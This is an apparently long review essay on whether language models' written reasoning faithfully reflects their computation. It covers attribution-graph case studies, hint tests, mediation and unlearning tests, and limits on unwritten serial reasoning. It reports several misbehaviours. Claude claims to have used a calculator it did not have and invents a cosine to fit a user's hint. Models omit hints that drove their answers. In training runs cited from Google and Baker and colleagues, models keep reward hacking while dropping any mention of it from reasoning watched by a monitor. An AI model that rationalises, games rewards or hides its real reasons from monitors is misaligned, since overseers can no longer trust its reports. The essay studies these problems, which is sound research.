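Dutta and colleagues traced the routes without switching any off, to avoid self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for the disabled part. *The Hydra Effect* describes self-repair for whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found it for single attention heads, across the full range of text that models train on. The compensation for heads was partial and noisy, and its size varied between them.

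When researchers remove part of a language model, its answer can survive for two reasons. A backup component may start to supply the answer, or a component that was suppressing it may weaken. Late layers often suppress the word the model ranks highest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-studied case in which a model completes a sentence with a person's name. When researchers removed the heads that supply the name, a backup head took over, and the heads that suppress the name also weakened. Only the backup is a second route to the answer, because weaker suppression doesn't supply the name.

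Disabling a component means replacing its output, usually with zero or an average. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each replacement as a dose whose size depends on the value chosen and can fall outside the range of the model's normal activity. An apparent repair may then be partly a reaction to an unnatural input.

These experiments concern components within a single forward pass, so they are only an analogy for deleting a sentence. The model should compensate more easily for a deleted sentence, though, because every later pass can go back to the question and work out the missing step again.

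### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows both routes in enough detail to compare them with Claude's own account. On the approximate route, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a memorised entry, like one in an addition table, for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

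Claude's own account was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The reply partly matches the graph, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But it omits the approximate route and adds a carrying step that doesn't appear in the graph. Barez and colleagues class this type of case as "lossy, not false", which fits the reply's account of the ones digit better than its account of the carrying. The graph captures only a small fraction of the model's computation, so we can't rule out that some carrying took place.

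There is good evidence that the exact route is real. The same feature for 6 plus 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating human explanations, but learns to do them by whatever method training produces. The schoolbook account may therefore just be the usual thing to write when someone asks how to add two numbers, rather than an attempt to defend the answer.

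Claude gave this account after answering, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning written before an answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later passes could have used the carried 1. Claude might then have reached its answer at least partly by the schoolbook method.

### A cosine worked out backwards

In another case, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

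The graph shows that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by. The actual cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new one.

The same check was run on a problem that Claude could do, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows Claude computing the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

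The addition account only leaves something out, whereas the cosine account is a rationalisation. Adding "I also estimated that the sum was near 92" to the addition account would make it more complete, and its claim about the 6 and the 9 would still be true. Adding "I got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5" to the cosine account would contradict its claim that 0.8 is the cosine, so that claim would have to be withdrawn.

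The cosine text may still have affected the answer, even though it misdescribes where the 0.8 came from. The forward pass that wrote the final 4 could have multiplied the written 0.8 by 5, in which case the hint reached the answer through the false step.

Lindsey and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they chose prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. Their graphs don't explain why Claude paid attention to the hint, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

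### Solutions recovered from failed reasoning

If written reasoning is only a partial report, a model's activations might contain a correct solution even when its text is wrong. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for such cases in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. They ran each problem twice, once asking for steps and once for only the final number. Llama got 85% right with steps and 9% without.

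They then copied the activations at one layer of one reasoning token, pasted them into the last prompt token of the direct run, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token at about half of the layers, roughly 3,000 times per problem for Llama. At least one paste led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 210 that Llama had got wrong with its own reasoning.

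One success in 3,000 attempts is a lenient standard. On the problems where Llama's reasoning had failed, typically about 8% of the pastes worked. When the researchers replaced the activations in successful pastes with random ones of the same size, 21% still gave the right answer, so most of the successes did depend on what the pasted activations contained.

It's less clear that the pasted activations contained a solution. The model could write up to 400 tokens after the paste. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution but only 10.8% when it gave just a number, little better than with no paste. Activations from verbs worked more than twice as often as those from the results of calculations, and early tokens worked better than late ones. When the model had enough room to write, pasting from the single best early position and layer recovered 71% to 80% of problems. A finished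 solution should be easier to find near the end of the reasoning, so the early pastes may mainly have switched the direct run back to writing out steps.

One example supports this. The problem asks how many jellyfish five springs create in four hours if each creates one per second. Llama's original reasoning wrongly gave 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000. After a paste from one of the lowest layers, at part of the word "jellyfish", Llama wrote the correct total, 72,000. A layer that low is unlikely to contain the answer, so the model more likely redid the multiplication correctly.

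*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up on 25 tasks, reports a more striking gain. For each question, its method averages the activations whose pastes succeeded and subtracts half the average of those whose pastes failed. It then turns the activations at the end of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary reasoning, and it wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

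But the method needs the correct answer to sort successes from failures, so the direction may just encode that answer. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the successful pastes are the ones that made the model say "yes", so their average pushes it towards "yes". Turning the activations towards the average of the failures cut accuracy to 9%, far below chance on the tasks with two options. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task did not help, and neither did a first attempt to predict the direction from the prompt. The 85% is therefore not the share of questions that Llama had already solved internally.

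Wang, who favours hidden states over the text, relies partly on evidence of this kind, in which changing activations alters a model's reasoning. Wang writes that this view would weaken if experiments that match the amount of computation repeatedly showed that changing the text has more effect than changing the activations, or that extra computation alone explains the gains. The pasting experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because pasting changes both the activations and how much the model goes on to write.

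*State over Tokens* (2025) gives another reason to expect the text to be partial. It treats the written tokens as a working state that holds what the next pass needs, not a record of how the model got there. In the digit puzzle, the model would write "15,784" whether it multiplied exactly or combined an estimate with a last digit, so a reader can infer almost nothing about the method from the number, even though the next step depends on it. On this view, later steps can depend on written reasoning that poorly describes the computation that produced it.

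### Matching sentences to pathways

To tell a compressed report from a rationalisation, researchers can check whether the steps in the text match active pathways, and whether changing a pathway changes the sentence about it. The cosine case shows that they need both checks. Suppressing the division features changed the written 0.8, so the sentence depended on a pathway, but not on the one it described.

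As with the next-word probes of Han and colleagues, a match at the moment of writing "Texas" is nearly guaranteed, so it wouldn't show whether "Texas" helped to produce "Austin". To test that, researchers would have to examine the activations that already favour the answer before the reasoning starts, and change them at that point.

The table shows three such changes for the Dallas question and what each reading predicts the model would write.

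| Change before the reasoning starts | Compressed report | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Dallas is in California, so Sacramento | Dallas is in California, so Sacramento |
| Push the answer to Sacramento but leave "Texas" in place | Dallas is in Texas, followed by an answer that doesn't fit | Dallas is in California, so Sacramento |
| Remove "Texas" but leave the direct link to "Austin" | Austin, with no mention of the state | Dallas is in Texas, so Austin |

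The first change can't separate the readings because it alters both the step and the answer, whereas each of the other two alters only one. Pushing only the answer resembles the steering by Cox and colleagues, which produced both kinds of text but also acted on the answer tokens. If "Texas" is removed, the model could retrieve it again while writing, so researchers would need to check whether it had returned to the activations before calling the sentence a rationalisation.

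Jia and Mu note that circuit tracing, the method behind the attribution graphs, takes a lot of labour and covers only individual examples. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to automate the comparison. They pick a few important tokens in each sentence of reasoning and trace the circuit behind them. They then build two graphs of how the sentences relate, one from the circuits and one from the model's average activations over each sentence. Their unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs. It outperformed the other detectors they compared on four sets of labelled reasoning.

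A large distance doesn't show which sentence is wrong, or whether the model left something out or made something up. Both graphs also come from the model's activations as it writes or reads the sentences, so a rationalisation that the model produces in an orderly way could score well. The labels rest on signs of unfaithfulness that people can observe, so they may miss a hidden route like the estimate near 92.

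*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) comes closer to comparing content. It expresses both the activations and the visible text as weights on the same vocabulary, then tracks how each changes during the reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end. Many models have already settled on an answer by then, so agreement at that point is weak evidence that the earlier steps contributed to it.

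## The dispute over whether written reasoning explains an answer

Tracing circuits is slow, so most of the argument over whether written reasoning explains a model's answer has relied on a faster method, the hint test. Researchers plant a clue in the prompt and check whether the model switches to the answer the clue suggests. If it switches but its written reasoning never mentions the clue, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. The test doesn't show when the model settled on that answer or whether the reasoning helped it get there.

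Barez and colleagues relied heavily on hint tests when they first published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* in July 2025. That December, Zaman and Srivastava replied that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful. ACL, a major language processing conference, published their paper in July 2026. Barez and colleagues revised their own paper in November 2026, and some of the changes bring the two sides closer.

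### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

In the revised paper, Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it describes a "correct causal abstraction" of the computation behind the answer, meaning a simplified but accurate account of what caused what. They break this definition into four conditions and give the example of a model that finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm by writing that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

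A step lacks *causal relevance* if someone could replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. *Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning the hint, the earlier steps are all correct but the answer came from the hint. *Completeness* requires the text to disclose every critical cause of the answer. *Soundness* requires the steps to meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

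Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. The revised paper describes it as "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but contradicts this a paragraph later by calling all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model adds the sides up wrongly and writes down exactly what it did, its text is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. The 2025 version was stricter, since it required a faithful explanation to be procedurally correct.

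Causal relevance is the condition that matters most for answers that a model settles early. Suppose again that a model reaches "Canberra" at the question mark by way of Australia, and then writes that the Opera House is in Australia. Negating that sentence would probably not change the answer, so the sentence fails the test for relevance even though it accurately describes the computation. A compressed report of a settled answer can therefore never be faithful if a "step" is a sentence, however accurate the report is, but it can be if a "step" is the computation that the sentence describes. Barez and colleagues use both senses. Their negation test is about sentences, but when they discuss checking a model's activations, they ask whether each written step has corresponding activations that affect the answer.

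### What the revision changed

The main conclusion in both versions is that written reasoning is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. Even in 2025, Barez and colleagues did not require the text to match the internal computation one to one. They make this more explicit in the revision, where they write that a chain of thought need not verbalise every computation to be faithful and may work as an idealised model of what happened.

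They also now distinguish between kinds of failure by how much a reader can still learn from the text.

| Failure | Example | Conditions it breaks | What the reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | The model adopts an answer planted in the prompt and argues for it | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Little about the cause; the text is actively misleading |
| Silent error correction | The model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses 13 without comment | Relevance, completeness, soundness | The answer is correct, though the stated route may be wrong |
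| Latent shortcuts | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating, and describes only carrying the one | Completeness | Useful after validation, because the text is incomplete and not false |

The 2025 version said that shortcuts made the explicit reasoning "irrelevant or incorrect". The revision accepts that the written reasoning can still affect the answer when the model also has a shortcut to the same answer.

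A smaller but equally important edit concerns a case where Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4 to a made-up cosine of 0.8. In 2025, Barez and colleagues wrote that internal analysis had shown that the intermediate tokens had little causal effect on the answer. The revision keeps only the claim that the hint drove the outcome. The attribution graph supports no more than that, because Claude may still have used the written 0.8 to get 4.

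The revision also accepts that models depend on written reasoning to answer complex questions, and proposes that researchers identify which tasks this applies to. It recommends that people keep using the text for both monitoring and communication, whereas the first version mentioned only communication.

### Counting the papers that rely on the text

To find out how often researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to early June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. They used GPT-4o to sort each paper, based on excerpts, into one of five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the written reasoning for safety.

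The central claims of 217 papers depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Of these, 186 assumed this in their method, for example to diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and 31 relied on it to oversee a model or to argue that it was safe to deploy. Another 152 papers presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not use it for anything else.

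The first version of the paper had counted 244 papers by the looser standard of whether they regarded chain of thought as an interpretability technique at all. The revision changed the share most for autonomous systems, where it fell from 17 of 27 papers (63%) to 14 of 37 (38%). In medicine it hardly moved, from 16 of 42 (38%) to 14 of 35 (40%). Barez and colleagues describe the practice as notably more common in high-stakes fields, which is true of these two. In law and finance the share was 3 of 13 (23%), and one paper fewer would have put it well below the average.

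The count measures what authors assume, and in some of the papers the assumption may be justified. Reading a model's working on long calculations to find its mistakes may be reasonable, but reading its reasons for a one-word classification probably isn't. Barez and colleagues found no decline in such claims over the period, but the sample ends a month before the first version appeared, so it can't show whether researchers have become more careful since.

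### Hint tests from 2023 to 2026

The evidence that Barez and colleagues cite for rationalisation starts with the study by Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose prompts always put the correct option in the same position. When that pattern led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. (The introduction to the 2025 version misreported this as models changing their answers in up to 36% of cases.)

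Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on reasoning models and counted how often they acknowledged the hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues write that the models "almost never admitted" the influence, which seems too strong for a rate of 39%. They also cite a study by Chua and Evans that found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had not trained to reason at length. The 20-point gap between the two R1 results suggests that the rate depends a good deal on which hints researchers use and who decides what counts as a mention.

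The acknowledgement rates reported in 2026 are mostly higher and vary even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a pattern of marks, data attached to the question and a leaked grading script. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was only 35.5% for "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer, and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the wish to agree with a user.

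The test is harder to run on the newest commercial models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show only a summary of the reasoning for many of them, so if the summary doesn't mention the hint, a researcher can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. Newer Claude models also follow planted hints less often than older ones, especially when the hint points to a wrong answer, which leaves fewer responses to judge.

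Researchers can test a correct hint only on questions that the model got wrong without it, because they need to see the answer change. But a model that answers the same question twice will sometimes get it right the second time even without a hint. The test then counts the model as having followed the hint without acknowledging it, when it may have solved the problem itself. In 2026, models from all the main developers acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, and this miscounting accounts for part of the difference.

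Some evidence comes from tests that use no hints. Arcuschin, who also co-wrote *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, and colleagues compared answers to pairs of questions. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model may answer "yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". At least one of the two chains of thought must then argue for something false. A single pair might only show that the model remembers a fact unreliably, but the same result over many pairs would look more like a bias towards "yes" that does not appear in the reasoning.

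### Two other tests of the same texts

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test, then checked whether the written reasoning that failed it would pass other tests. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions on school science and general knowledge. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. The researchers kept the responses in which the model switched to the suggested option.

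At least 80% of these responses were unfaithful under the hint test for every combination of model, questions and hint, and nearly all were unfaithful when the hint was the metadata or the black squares.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a single ellipsis, kept the hint in the prompt, and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning texts met this test, and for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares, 60% did. The researchers had to leave out many responses from Llama-3-8B because it often wrote empty or broken reasoning when the prompt contained a hint.

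Their other test, which Tutek and colleagues designed, changes the model's weights. The model is retrained just enough to unlearn one written step, then answers without any reasoning. A text passes if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the texts passed with every hint and question set, and the results for Llama-3-8B were similar with one exception. Gemma-3-4B-it showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the ellipsis test and lower on unlearning.

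The two tests measure different things, and the unlearning test is more relevant to settled answers because it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. The researchers check the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning first, so a change in that answer can't come from the written text. If a model writes that penguins can't fly, and making it unlearn that sentence changes its immediate answer, then it was probably using that knowledge, or something stored close to it, even when it wrote nothing. This is some evidence for a compressed report, in which a written step accurately describes a computation that didn't need the step to be written out.

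However, the pass mark is low, because a text needs only one step that makes a difference. If retraining a model on any one step changed its answer by accident 13% of the time, a text with five steps would pass by accident about half the time. The method includes a constraint that limits damage to the rest of the model, but longer texts still pass more easily.

The ellipsis test has a different weakness. If the professor suggests C, and the model invents a false reason for C and then relies on it, removing the text may change the answer. The text would then pass the test, even though it would mislead anyone who read it to find out why the model chose C.

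### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many texts leave out the hint because any account in words has to be selective, and that the model might mention it if it had more room. Simply allowing longer texts doesn't work well, because models may stop early anyway, so the researchers drew more responses to the same question. Of the *n* responses in which the model switches to the hinted answer, *c* mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from the *n* mentions it is

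faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated this for *k* from 1 to 32.

With the professor's hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose. Qwen3-32B, a larger model tested with thinking mode on, improved with all three hints, but most with the professor's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved clearly only with the professor's hint.

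The formula makes a score of 0.9 easier to reach than it sounds. If only 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84. People normally read one response to a question, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for them. The researchers also gave the models more attempts, not more tokens per attempt, so the results don't show that tight token limits cause the omissions, as the abstract suggests they do.

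Zaman and Srivastava discuss two explanations for a rising curve. The hint may shape the reasoning in every response, though the model mentions it only in some. Or the model may be faithful only occasionally, and the measure may pick out those occasions. They prefer the first explanation, for reasons that seem weak to me. They point out that the score increases steadily with *k*, but under the formula it can never fall, and it will rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. They also argue that occasional faithfulness would make the curves rise similarly for every hint. But if a model mentions black squares in one response out of a thousand, its curve will look flat up to *k* = 16 under either explanation.

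The automatic judge is a bigger problem. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a text mentioned the hint and relied on it. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. A judge would get these scores if, for example, 16 of 100 texts acknowledged the hint and it flagged 14 texts, only five of them correctly. It would wrongly flag nine of the other 84 texts, or about 11%. At that rate, false alarms alone would push faithful@16 above 0.8 even if no text mentioned the hint. The flat curves for metadata and black squares show that the judge doesn't raise false alarms that often for every hint, but the height of the curve for the professor's hint is uncertain.

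The main risk in the ellipsis and unlearning tests is that some texts classed as not mentioning the hint did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### How the hint reaches the answer

Their best evidence comes from measuring the hint's direct and indirect effects, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The reasoning moved the models towards the professor's answer even when the prompt didn't mention a professor.

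How much of the effect went through the text depended on the model and the hint. With the professor's hint, the direct effect, which bypasses the text, was clearly larger for Gemma on two of the three sets of questions, while the indirect effect, which goes through the text, was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. With the metadata hint, the direct effect generally dominated. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this hint gives the model the answer, which encourages it to adopt that answer and then write a justification. More of the effect went through the text with the black squares, which are a subtler hint.

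The ellipsis test on the two larger models gave a matching result. Up to 72% of the silent texts passed with black squares, but almost none did with metadata, except for some that Qwen3-32B wrote on one set of questions. The paper that argues most strongly against calling written reasoning a rationalisation therefore includes one kind of hint for which that description mostly fits.

With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions that the researchers tried. When they took the reasoning it wrote with the hint in the prompt and pasted it after the plain question, the hinted answer became less likely. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the text of reasoning models may suppress the hinted answer when the hint is implicit. The effect is probably limited, because the model hadn't favoured the hinted option to begin with and its probability had little room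 to fall. But if the model still switched to that option, it did so despite its written reasoning, and a reader would do worse by trusting the text than by ignoring it.

The researchers treat it as a separate point that silent texts lower the probability of the other options as well as raising that of the hinted one. These are largely the same change, because the probabilities of all the options add up to nearly 1. The two measures can differ only to the extent that the model gives probability to tokens that aren't options.

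They also looked for the hint inside the model while it wrote. Using a lens on texts that don't mention a professor, they found words such as "Stanford" and "professor" among the five highest-ranked at some layers. These words tended to appear near the word "answer", after words like "however", and at the start of numbered steps. They selected the places where such words turned up, so the examples don't show how often this happens, but the examples do suggest that the hint can stay active while the model writes a text that doesn't mention it, as the positive indirect effects would lead us to expect.

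### Incomplete or unfaithful

The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava say they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend checking the text with other methods. Barez and colleagues cite them on how hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. They also accept that even if a model often mentioned the hints, this would not prove that the other steps in its text affected the answer.

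The two groups still disagree about whether a text that omits the hint, here the professor's opinion, is unfaithful or only incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness as alignment between the text and the computation that mattered for the decision. If the professor's opinion makes a model look for reasons to choose C, and those reasons then raise the probability of C, the text is part of how the opinion affected the answer. Leaving out the professor then makes the text incomplete, not unfaithful. For Barez and colleagues, the opinion is a critical cause of the answer, so a text that omits it fails their completeness condition and is unfaithful.

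Zaman and Srivastava are right that written reasoning can affect an answer even if it omits one of the answer's causes. Their mediation results show this directly, so a failed hint test doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. Their argument from compression explains why a text must leave something out, but not why a model should leave out the professor. Mentioning the professor takes one sentence, and the models in these experiments wrote several sentences of other reasons. The argument works much better for Claude's estimate that 36 + 59 is somewhere near 92, which is only one of many small computations behind the answer.

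Whether written reasoning explains an answer also depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader checking whether C is correct can assess the argument for C on its merits, without considering the professor's opinion. But a text that never mentions that opinion can't show what the model would have answered without it. Zaman and Srivastava define sufficient detail as whatever an observer would need to reproduce the model's prediction. A text that argues for C and concludes C meets that standard, but it doesn't let the observer predict that the model would have switched to B if the professor had preferred B.

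Barez and colleagues' main claim is that written reasoning is not *sufficient* as an explanation. A few clear cases, such as those from Turpin and colleagues and the Claude cosine example, are enough to show this, because nobody can tell from the text alone which other responses are like them. Barez and colleagues also claim that unfaithfulness is systematic, which needs much more evidence. They would have to know how often it happens in ordinary use, and hint tests are poor evidence for that because researchers plant a cue they expect to work and then study only the responses where it did.

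Researchers who look beyond planted hints find cases that fit neither label well. *Would this change your answer?* reports reasoning that gives no false cause but leaves out so much that nobody could predict the model's action from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) criticises most tests for giving one verdict on a whole response without examining what each step contributes. One text can contain a step that the answer depends on, a true but unnecessary remark and an invented reason, and a single score does not distinguish them.

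Barez and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that they are not asking too much of language models, even though people also rationalise their decisions. First, lawyers' and doctors' accounts can be checked against documents, whereas people often use a model's reasoning without any such check. Second, training can push a model to keep its real objectives out of its text. Third, researchers may inspect a model's activations, which they could not do to a person in the same way. The second reason is the strongest, because it concerns what the text will look like in the future as well as now.

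### A penalty that made shortcuts quieter

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to safety for its newest model. To estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning, Google analysed one of its existing runs, which penalised reward hacks, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty in that run also covered the reasoning.

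Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only that text might have concluded that the model was behaving better. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

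If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of them did, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. On those figures, the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end of training. The steep fall in hacking-related words may be partly because the model had begun to describe the hacks in milder terms.

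Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although the comparison covers only two runs. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to cheat.

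Compression can't account for this, because the model had as much room to mention its shortcuts at the end of training as at the start, and the text that disappeared was the kind the penalty had discouraged. Zaman and Srivastava warn against the opposite mistake of training models to mention hints so that they score well on hint tests. Either kind of training can change how often a model mentions a cause without changing how much that cause affects its answer.

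## When the answer cannot be reached without writing

The model in Google's training run could stop mentioning its shortcuts because it could take them without writing about them. But when a question takes more steps than a model can do in one forward pass, the model has to write some of them out or it will probably get the answer wrong.

### Ten steps and one pass

Take a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 58, ten rounds give 29, 88, 44, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26 and 13. A model can't easily skip ahead, because what to do in each round depends on the number from the round before.

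Suppose a model has 30 layers and needs five of them for each round. A single pass uses all its layers to get through six rounds and reach 34. Information can't move back to lower layers within that pass, so the model can't apply the rule again. But if it writes "34", the next pass can start from that number and has enough layers for the last four rounds. Real models don't divide their layers so neatly, but they face the same constraint.

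Whether a question is too long to answer without writing depends on the longest chain of steps that each need the previous result, in whatever method the model has learned. The number of steps in the wording is a poor guide to this. Adding 7 to 58 ten times is ten steps as worded, but a model that multiplies first needs only two. Adding up sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions, but a model that works in pairs needs only four rounds, because it can do additions that don't depend on each other in the same layer.

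Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish written reasoning that works as *rationalisation* from reasoning that works as *computation*. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they showed that the text becomes a necessary part of the computation once a task is difficult enough. This may be why R1's text revealed its answer as early as its activations did only when the questions were hard, and why Cox and colleagues' early probes did worst on logical deduction. "Difficult" has to mean requiring a long chain of steps, because most historians might be unable to answer a question about an obscure treaty that a model could answer with one lookup.

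### How much fits in one pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a model's **opaque serial depth** as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. They break the network into a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the one whose longest path is shortest. They also limit the circuit's size, because a big enough lookup table could give any answer in a few steps.

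Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds. The bound is 4,490 operations for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so 27 times as many parameters allow only about 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly matters. For the largest model, the bound for a text of *T* tokens is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

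which means that doubling the text adds only 20 operations.

Models fall far short of the bound set by their design when researchers count whole steps of reasoning. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used path-finding puzzles that control how many dependent steps a model must take before it answers. Tiny models trained from scratch, with feedback only on the final answer, learned strategies of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few worked examples in its prompt. Models that had learned a strategy could carry it out for up to eight steps, so part of the limit is in discovering the method. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports that models manage several times more unwritten steps when training also supervises the intermediate ones.

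The limit also depends on the network's design. In networks that pass an internal state from each token to the next, the longest unreadable path grows with the length of the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the measure that developers could calculate before training a model. It finds that, across models with public weights, the measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

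### What current models can answer at once

Studies of early answers use many questions that a model can easily answer in one pass. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models that don't reason internally got 68% to 95% right on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, even when limited to 32 tokens, so early answers on these benchmarks are unsurprising.

Questions that chain several facts are a harder test. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and must answer without writing anything first. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

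| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini were measured with a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which helped both models. No model did much better than chance on four facts. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

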